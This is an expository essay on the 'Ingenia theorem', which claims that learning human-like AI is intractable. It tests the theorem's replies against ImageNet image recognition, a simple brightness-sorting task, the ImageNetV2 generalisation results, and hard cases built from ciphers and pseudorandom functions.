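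Defenders could try to remove the qualifier one assumption at a time, by precisely stating something plausibly true of human behaviour and proving that learning is still intractable for distributions that satisfy it. The café example, in which a waiter's list of drinks encodes an arbitrary problem, does this for the assumption that people speak grammatically. A similar proof for limits on human memory and attention would be much more interesting, because the customer in the café could not stay within those limits.

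## Image recognition as a test of the three replies

Engineers have already built machines that learn a task which fits the formal statement of the Ingenia theorem as well as human behaviour does. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels that name an object in each. Its best-known version, which researchers used for an annual contest, has 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to kitchen tools. Guerzhoy observes that one can replace "AGI" with image recognition on ImageNet throughout the proof and leave its mathematical structure unchanged:

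| In the formal problem | Original reading | ImageNet reading |
|---|---|---|
| String s | Situation | Photograph |
| String b | Behaviour | Label |
| B_s | Behaviours that humans might show | Correct labels |
| Algorithm A | Human-like AI | Image classifier |

As before, the reduction takes samples from any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, but now it treats the strings as photographs and the two labels as "dog" and "not dog", and inputs them to a supposed learner of image recognition. If that learner were efficient, it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no efficient method can learn to label photographs.

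In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. On test photographs from the 2010 contest, the network's first choice of category was right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a blind guess. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves cite this network as an example of how large the programs in their model can be.

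Guerzhoy thinks this contradiction also shows that the proof is incorrect. But the contradiction alone allows three conclusions: the formalisation may be wrong, so that the formal problem isn't image recognition; the proof may be flawed; or the task may be intractable even though it has been done.

The last of these is less absurd than it sounds. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in a computer-chip problem. Success on one instance doesn't refute an intractability result. To rule out this conclusion, a critic needs a task with instances of every size and a learner that provably handles all of them.

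### Sorting images by brightness

A much simpler task than ImageNet meets this need, namely sorting images by whether their average brightness exceeds 128. Each pixel in a greyscale image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so 128 is about halfway.

Suppose Ingenia knows that an image counts as bright if its average exceeds some threshold, but doesn't know that the threshold is 128. She collects m labelled images and uses the lowest average among the bright ones as her threshold. She calls a new image bright if its average is at least that high.

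Her threshold can't be too low, because every bright example has an average above 128. She can therefore make only one kind of mistake, which is to call an image dark when its average lies above 128 but below her threshold. Now start at 128 and move upwards until the images in between make up 1 percent of everything the source produces. If at least one of her examples falls in this range, her threshold does too, and she will misjudge at most 1 percent of new images. (If fewer than 1 percent of all images are bright, she can't exceed that error rate anyway.)

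She misses the target only if all m examples fall outside the range. Each does so with probability 1 − 0.01, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − 0.01)^m. To be 95 percent confident, she needs

(1 − 0.01)^m ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 examples are enough. If the averages were spread evenly between 78 and 178, the range would run from 128 to 129, and her threshold would typically end up around 128.3.

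The size of the images doesn't enter this calculation, so Ingenia needs 299 examples whether the images have a thousand pixels or ten million. The time needed to add up the images grows only in proportion to their size. For 299 images of ten million pixels, Ingenia needs about three billion additions, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The task is therefore tractable in the strict sense.

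Yet the same substitution works here. Replacing "behaviour" with "brightness label" in the proof gives the statement that no efficient method can learn to sort images by brightness. Nobody can reply that an intractable task was done anyway, because this task is provably tractable. The reduction need not be at fault either, since it can be sound for a learner that must cope with arbitrary distributions. That leaves the first conclusion, that the formal problem isn't the task it is named after. This is the same mistake as using one letter, D, for two distributions.

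### The replies applied to photographs

Nobody could write down the probabilities with which different photographs occur when AlexNet was built in 2012, and nobody can now. If engineers who don't know the true distribution needed a method that works on all sampleable distributions, AlexNet's designers would have needed one too, and by the theorem no efficient one exists. They instead used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about a dog's ear in one corner helps it find ears in the others. Guerzhoy mentions this as an inductive bias that researchers believe suits natural images.

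The modest version of the first reply, that ignorance leaves the engineer without a guarantee, was true of image recognition. The designers had no guarantee that their systems would learn to classify photographs, but the systems did learn.

Ingenia does have a guarantee in the brightness task, even though she doesn't know the distribution there either. A distribution of situation-behaviour pairs combines how often each situation occurs with which behaviours go with it. Guerzhoy separates these two parts when he argues that both are highly structured in human beings. Ingenia knows nothing about the first part, but this doesn't weaken her guarantee, which comes entirely from knowing the form of the labelling rule. Her 299 examples are enough whether the source produces holiday snaps, X-rays or random dots.

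The second reply, that a general intelligence must handle new and changing situations, also applies to photographs. People constantly photograph new products and fashions with new cameras, and AlexNet's test photographs were all new to it. If novelty alone required mastering every distribution, recognising objects in new photographs would require that too.

A change in the images can still cause errors, even in the brightness task. Suppose that Ingenia's threshold is 128.3 and that a new camera produces only images with averages between 128 and 128.3. She will wrongly call every image dark. But the task is still tractable, because a few labelled examples from the new camera would lower her threshold and fix most of the errors.

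The third reply requires a more precise specification of what makes photographs learnable than anyone has given. The random hierarchy model is a step towards one, but it came twelve years after AlexNet, which learned to classify photographs without such a specification.

The structure of the photographs alone doesn't explain why image recognition worked, because the trick from the café example applies to them too. Suppose a photograph of a harbour has n pixels, with each pixel's brightness stored as eight binary digits. Replacing the last digit of each pixel with one bit of a string from Perfect-vs-Chance changes its brightness by at most one step out of 255, so every version looks like the same harbour. If each version gets its string's label, and the programming language has an instruction for reading the last digits, the theorem's hard cases all reappear as natural-looking photographs.

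ImageNet must therefore be learnable partly because of how its labels relate to its pictures. Whether a photograph shows a dog depends on ears, fur and legs, and doesn't change if somebody alters the last digit of every pixel's value.

The three replies don't establish the headline claim, because their premises are equally true of photographs, and for photographs the conclusion is false. A defender would have to identify a difference between human behaviour and ImageNet, and show that it makes human behaviour hard to learn. The comparison isn't evidence that machines can learn to behave like people, because there may well be such a difference. The obvious candidates are size, generality and the errors that classifiers make on new photographs.

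### Fixed size and growing n

The reply from size has a basis in the 2024 paper, where van Rooij and colleagues allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable in practice for "trivially simple situations (small n)", but say that the resources required become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. ImageNet classifiers work on inputs of a fixed size. AlexNet took images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.2 million bits at eight bits per value. A defender can say that the theorem is about what happens as n grows, so success at one value of n is irrelevant.

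This is correct for ImageNet. Guerzhoy writes that learning to classify its images "clearly" isn't intractable, which is a little hasty. "Intractable" in the technical sense applies only to problems defined for inputs of every size, and nobody has defined ImageNet that way. The brightness example avoids this problem because its learner succeeds for every n.

This reply also weakens the defender's case, because if success at one size can't count against the theorem, the theorem alone is no evidence about what will happen at any particular size, including the size of the situations that people deal with. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000,000,000) steps needs exponential time, but the exponent is only 0.0012 at 1.2 million bits, and the method takes just 1,024 steps even at ten billion bits. Polynomial time doesn't guarantee a practical method either, since one that takes n^100 steps is already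 hopeless at n = 10. Van Rooij and colleagues would need a numerical lower bound at the sizes that matter for human behaviour to support their conclusion about the next few decades, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

A photograph of 1.2 million bits is also hard to call trivially simple. If learning took 2ⁿ steps at that size, the number of steps would have more than 360,000 digits, yet AlexNet's designers trained it in less than a week.

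Finally, suppose that n does grow, because cameras get sharper. A learner can shrink each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels, and then classify it as AlexNet did. The extra work grows only in proportion to n. In the formal problem, n is just the length of the string that encodes the situation, and the number of possible behaviours stays fixed. A defender will object that a sharper picture of a dog contains nothing new that matters, whereas human situations become more complicated as they get longer. That may be true, but someone would have to add that kind of complexity to the definition and prove the theorem again.

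### A narrow task and a general mind

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish a chess program, which works with a fixed board, a limited number of pieces and a small set of rules, from a mind that can turn to any problem. In the preprint of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest grant that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. Sorting ImageNet pictures into 1,000 fixed categories looks like one of those tasks, so a defender can say that the theorem doesn't cover it.

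No step of the proof depends on generality. The hard cases come from Perfect-vs-Chance and have only two possible behaviours, fewer than ImageNet. The formal definition comes closest to generality in its minimum requirement for the programming language, which a language for feedforward neural networks such as AlexNet meets. The exemption for narrow tasks is a sensible judgment about particular tasks, but it is not part of the theorem.

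Generality could still make learning harder. Learning everything people do includes learning to recognise dogs, but a machine may be able to do that and nothing else. AlexNet's success is therefore weak evidence that the rest of human behaviour is learnable. But a defender who argues this way accepts the critics' point that the difficulty of learning depends on the task, whereas the proof treats all tasks alike.

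ImageNet is also partly a record of human behaviour. To build it, researchers collected candidate photographs from the internet and paid online workers to say whether each one showed a given object. The labels record their answers. In Ingenia's terms, the situation is a photograph with a question such as "Is there a beagle in this picture?", and the behaviour is the answer.

Van Rooij and colleagues include perception among the capacities their result covers. A classifier with 1,000 labels captures only a small part of perception, so it doesn't contradict them. But it does show that a machine learned a piece of real human behaviour even though nobody knew its distribution, new cases kept turning up, and nobody had specified its structure.

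### Accuracy on new photographs

A defender may also question whether the machines have learned to recognise images. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to look human-like in loose tests but fail rigorous ones, and they write that the errors "cannot be contained to be small". The best-known evidence of such failures for ImageNet dates from 2019.

By then, researchers had compared their models on the same test photographs for years, and many suspected that the models had become suited to those particular pictures. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals, and had online workers check the labels. The new set had 10,000 photographs,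 ten for each category.

Dozens of existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set. The best fell from about 83 percent to about 72, and a version of AlexNet fell from about 57 to 44. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a model that scored one point higher than another on the old photographs scored slightly more than one point higher on the new ones. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test set, the later models should have gained less on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they instead selected the photographs whose labels the workers agreed on most, the models scored about two points higher than on the original set.

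Later work explained much of the drop. Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by using the share of workers who accepted each label. With only a few workers per photograph, some unclear photographs get a high share by chance and enter the new set as if they were easy. Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and found that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

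Models also improved. In *Model Soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues reported a model that scored 90.9 percent on the original photographs and 84.2 percent on the new ones in ImageNetV2. The second score was higher than any model tested by Recht and colleagues had achieved on the original photographs.

The defender's best evidence comes from a comparison with people. Vaishaal Shankar, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people to use the 1,000 categories and tested them on both sets. The people were as accurate on the new photographs as on the old, while every model was less accurate on the new ones. The models' answers evidently depended on features of the photographs that made little difference to people, which is a good reason to doubt that the models see as people do.

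The errors on ImageNetV2 aren't a reason to think that image recognition is intractable. The new camera in the brightness example caused more errors, yet 299 examples are enough to learn that task. The theorem's standard is also much lower than human accuracy, since a learner need only beat guessing by a small margin. Even AlexNet, an old model, was right about 440 times as often on ImageNetV2 as someone guessing at random.

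## Ciphers and calculations done by hand: does human behaviour contain hard cases?

Human behaviour may differ from ImageNet in that people can follow instructions. Nobody labels photographs by applying a secret program to the last digits of their pixels, but a person with pencil, paper and enough patience could. If people carry out procedures like this, the human distribution may contain the theorem's hard cases, and a defender could repair the proof by pointing to them.

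Guerzhoy sets out this repair himself in order to argue against it. It starts from the premise that people can execute almost any algorithm, so some situation-behaviour pairs are the inputs and outputs of arbitrary programs. Van Rooij and colleagues supply this premise when they write that people can in principle compute any computable function with pen and paper. They use it to justify letting Ingenia write her programs in a powerful language, not to show that human data are hard to learn from.

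### A secret key and a pencil

In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round of SHA-256 with pencil and paper in just under 17 minutes. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles a message of any length into 256 bits. Hashing a short message takes 64 rounds, or about 18 hours at his pace.

Suppose a clerk has a secret key, a random 128-bit string. Whenever he receives another 128-bit string, he writes the key in front of it, works out the SHA-256 hash of the combined string and announces the first bit of the result. Ingenia records only the string he received (the situation) and the bit he announced (the behaviour).

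Guerzhoy gives hash functions as an example of behaviour that no efficient learner can predict, and describes them as non-invertible, meaning that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output. But a function can be hard to invert and still easy to predict. The SHA-256 algorithm is public, so if the clerk used no key, Ingenia could run it herself and predict every output correctly. She can't predict the clerk's outputs because she doesn't know the key.

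Changing one bit of the input to SHA-256 changes about half of the output bits, with no visible pattern, so the clerk's answer for one string gives Ingenia no useful information about his answer for a similar one. In principle, her data identify the key. A wrong key matches each recorded answer about half the time, so after 150 answers the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in four million. But a computer testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and nobody knows a much faster way to find the right one.

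Theorists make this precise with pseudorandom functions. These come in families, with one function for each key and longer keys as n grows. A family is pseudorandom if no efficient program can distinguish a function with a random key from a table filled in by coin tosses, even if the program can choose inputs and see the outputs.

No efficient learner can therefore predict such a function. Suppose a learner could get 60 percent of the answers right on fresh strings. Someone with an unknown function could train the learner on it and then test it on 1,000 fresh strings. If the function were a table of coin tosses, the fresh answers would be unrelated to the training data and the score would be about 50 percent. A score of 60 percent would show that the function had a key, so the learner would distinguish the two cases, which the definition rules out.

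If one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom functions. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) includes this connection in its list of equivalent learning tasks. Pseudorandom functions can be chosen at random efficiently, but no efficient learner can predict their values even slightly better than guessing, even if it picks its own questions.

With this repair, any given efficient learner would fail almost every time against a randomly chosen key, whereas the Ingenia proof shows only that each learner fails on some distribution, perhaps a different one each time. The repair would also remove the need for the size limit K and avoid a weakness that Guerzhoy finds in several arguments of this kind, that worst-case results don't account for average-case complexity. But the defender has to assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger assumption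 than the one behind the original proof. The key also has to be random, because a learner could have any one fixed secret built in, as *The subset parity learning problem* points out about a similar puzzle.

### What Ingenia can see

Guerzhoy finds it far from obvious that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads. Human working memory is small, so people who run complicated algorithms usually write down intermediate steps. He argues that learning may become easier if the data include those steps.

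Ingenia could find the clerk's key trivially if she saw his worksheet, because the key is on the first line. Even if he blacked out that line, each of the first four rounds adds a quarter of the key to a set of running totals, and everything else in the round is public. She could recover each quarter by comparing the totals before and after the round and subtracting. With a single worksheet, she could avoid searching through 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys.

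Recorded steps also help with the panel of 1,000 switches, whose lamp lights when an odd number of a secret set are up. Suppose someone who knows the set goes through the switches in order and notes after each one whether the count so far is odd or even. If a switch is up in at least one record, Ingenia can tell whether it belongs to the set by checking whether the count changed at that switch. With 20 records of random settings, the chance that any switch was never up is below 0.1 percent.

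But a small working memory is a weaker obstacle than it seems. In 1986 David Barrington proved that a person could evaluate any logical formula while keeping only a number from 1 to 5 in mind. The person follows a long list of instructions, each of which names a bit of the input and gives two ways of changing the number, one if the bit is 0 and one if it is 1. In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that are simple enough to compute this way and pseudorandom under standard assumptions. So someone with an ordinary memory could, in principle, compute a hard function without writing anything down. For a serious cipher, the list would probably be too long for anyone to finish. It would also have to stay secret, since Ingenia could follow it too.

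The repair therefore depends on hiding something from the learner, and Guerzhoy objects that this can make failure trivial. His example is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. The sender adds each bit of the message to the next bit of the pad and writes 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Without the pad, each encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the message. No learner could predict it, even with unlimited computing time, because the information isn't in the data. Guerzhoy calls this "not a natural or interesting problem" and says that learning is obviously impossible if someone picks the training data adversarially.

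The one-time pad isn't an instance of Ingenia's problem either, because van Rooij and colleagues guarantee her that a suitable algorithm exists, and no algorithm can predict fresh coin tosses. The clerk's cipher is a better example for the defender, because a short program that contains his key predicts all his answers. Guerzhoy allows that there may be a relevant difference between the one-time pad and less extreme cases, but says someone would have to argue for it.

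That argument would run into the paper's own definition of success, which counts a response as human-like if it is one that humans might give in the situation. Suppose there are 1,000 clerks with different keys. For any string, about half of them will answer 0 and half will answer 1. Both answers are then human-like, so a program that tosses a coin is always right. (The formal definition doesn't allow this case, because it requires at least one behaviour in every situation not to be human-like.)

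The defender can make some answers wrong only by asking for an imitation of one particular clerk, or of clerks who share a key. The paper permits this, since D may come from a single person's cognition. But a machine can fail to imitate one clerk and still be human-like. For example, a machine that can't guess a stranger's PIN is no less human-like, because people can't guess it either.

### Algorithms that are already in the data

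Guerzhoy also points out that people may only ever run algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. He thinks the learning problem would very likely be tractable if the training data contained Python code for all of them. Ingenia's data could well contain such code, because writing programs is human behaviour too. Her samples would include programmers writing code for SHA-256 as well as clerks computing it.

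Suppose Ingenia's data include 10,000 published algorithms, and a clerk without a key is using one of them. She can run all 10,000 on 40 of his strings and compare the results with his answers. An algorithm whose answers are unrelated to his will match all 40 with probability 1/2⁴⁰, so the chance that any wrong one does so is about one in 100 million. The test takes 400,000 runs. But in the theorem's hard cases, she may have to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, with no evidence in her data about where to start.

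*The subset parity learning problem* suggests that an advanced language model might also find the secret set of switches using what it has learned from mathematical texts, even though training it on examples of the puzzle would fail.

A defender can answer that people also invent algorithms. Someone could write a program by tossing coins, follow it for a year and then burn it. If the program was complicated enough, the record of inputs and outputs would be a hard case. But people usually invent algorithms for a purpose and build them from familiar parts, and a random program seems to serve no purpose besides secrecy.

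Guerzhoy's point is also limited, as he acknowledges, to explicit procedures such as ciphers and long division. Nobody has Python code that behaves like a person in general, or has shown that such code can be written.

### When nine situations in ten are hard

Even if the defender can answer all of these objections, Guerzhoy says that the repair would still have to show that the hard part of the data is "interesting", meaning that learning it matters in itself. But an interesting hard part wouldn't be enough to support the theorem's conclusion about people. The narrow system that passed AI-by-Learning by handling 1 percent of situations suggests why. A simple calculation that neither side makes applies the same reasoning to a mixture of hard and easy cases.

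Let every situation have two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, so that guessing scores 50 percent. Suppose that 90 percent of situations are hard and 10 percent are easy, and assume that no short program does noticeably better or worse than chance on the hard part. A program that is always right on the easy part then scores

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55.

This program beats guessing by five percentage points, far more than AI-by-Learning requires when n is large. An efficient learner that finds the program has therefore solved AI-by-Learning, even though the program cannot handle nine-tenths of human life.

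The assumption about short programs must also cover scores below chance, because a program that was wrong in every hard situation would score only 10 percent overall. With two behaviours, though, reversing the answers of a program that does worse than chance produces one that does better. The assumption holds in the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, where no program within the size limit has any real advantage. It doesn't quite hold for the clerk's cipher, because the program that contains his key is short and always right. But no efficient learner can find that program, so the calculation gives the same score for the programs a learner can find.

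The learner must also be able to learn the easy part from samples that mix easy and hard situations. If it can recognise the hard ones, perhaps because they begin with a request to encrypt something, it can ignore them. If it can't, nine-tenths of its labels will look like coin tosses. The counting method for hierarchical data would still work if it had about 100 times as many examples, but elimination would fail.

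More generally, if a fraction h of situations is hard and the learner masters all the others, its score is 1 − h/2:

| Hard situations | Score | Margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 45 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 55% | 5 points |
| 99% | 50.5% | 0.5 points |
| 99.99% | 50.005% | 0.005 points |

Even the smallest of these margins is non-negligible if the share of hard situations stays the same as n grows. The repair would work only if the share of easy situations became negligible. With situations of 1,000 bits and a required margin of 1/n², fewer than two situations in a million could be easy. The defender would have to show that practically everything people do is as unpredictable as the clerk's cipher, but returning a greeting is predictable and probably common enough to refute that.

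The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues chose works only if the distribution is hard throughout, as an arbitrary distribution can be. If only part of the distribution is hard, a learner can meet the standard by succeeding on the easy part alone.

The calculation also makes it hard to accept their claim that AI systems in practice "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". Under the conditions above, a system would meet that standard by handling one situation in ten. Their statement that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" is compatible with excellent performance. There are about 10³⁰¹ situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that failed in one of every thousand would be wrong in about 10²⁹⁸ of them.

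### Raising the standard to 99 percent

A defender can reply that nobody would call a program human-like for being right 55 percent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues would agree, since they describe their own bar as "extremely low". The defender could replace AI-by-Learning's condition with a much stricter one. This version of the argument is a reconstruction.

If 10 percent of situations are hard, an efficient learner can score at most 95 percent, so it could not meet a standard of 99 percent. Any share of hard situations above 2 percent would rule out that standard, or above 1 percent if the hard situations had so many possible answers that guessing almost never worked.

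With the higher standard, a small number of hard cases can now make the whole task intractable. But the defender can no longer use just any hard cases. They must be like the clerk's, in which a short program succeeds but no efficient learner can find it. If no short program did well on the hard part, no program within the size limit could reach 99 percent, not even one that reproduced human cognition exactly, and Ingenia would lose her guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists.

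A proof along these lines would first have to state and defend its standard. People themselves might not reach 99 percent. If the clerk's calculation has 1,000 steps and he gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, he will finish without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. If answers that result from slips count as human-like, then almost any answer might, and the case is no longer hard. If they don't count, the clerk fails the test of human-likeness. Alan Turing met a version of this problem in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In his sample conversation, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets a total that is off by 100. Turing thought that a machine would have to make such mistakes on purpose to pass as a person.

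The defender would also need evidence that more than 2 percent of situations are hard, and that the share stays above 2 percent as situations get larger. If someone meets 1,000 situations in a day, more than 20 of them would have to be hard. Even if a cipher took only ten minutes to work out by hand, everyone would have to spend more than three hours a day on ciphers. Most people would refuse to compute a hash by hand, so the human-like response would be a refusal, which is easy to learn.

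Finally, the defender would need evidence that people succeed in these cases without leaving steps that a learner could observe. Nobody has shown that people working without paper compute anything as hard to predict as a cipher. The hard cases might still be there rather than in ciphers, since most thinking leaves no written record and people can't explain how they recognise a face or find a tactful reply. Private information doesn't help the defender either, because if a reply depends on an argument two friends had last week, other people can't predict it any better than a machine can.

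The best candidate for a hard case might be a key that all people share, an inborn feature of the mind that affects everyone's responses but can't be worked out from them. People would then give consistent answers, unlike the 1,000 clerks with different keys, and a machine that lacked the key would be recognisably unlike a human. No one has found such a feature, and everyday behaviour gives little sign of one. Changing one bit of the clerk's string reverses his answer about half the time, whereas people usually give the same answer to "Coffee?" as to "Would you like a coffee?" A shared key is still possible, because 2 percent of behaviour could work like a cipher even if the rest didn't. The defender would have to find that 2 percent and show that efficient learners can't predict it, although people manage it easily.
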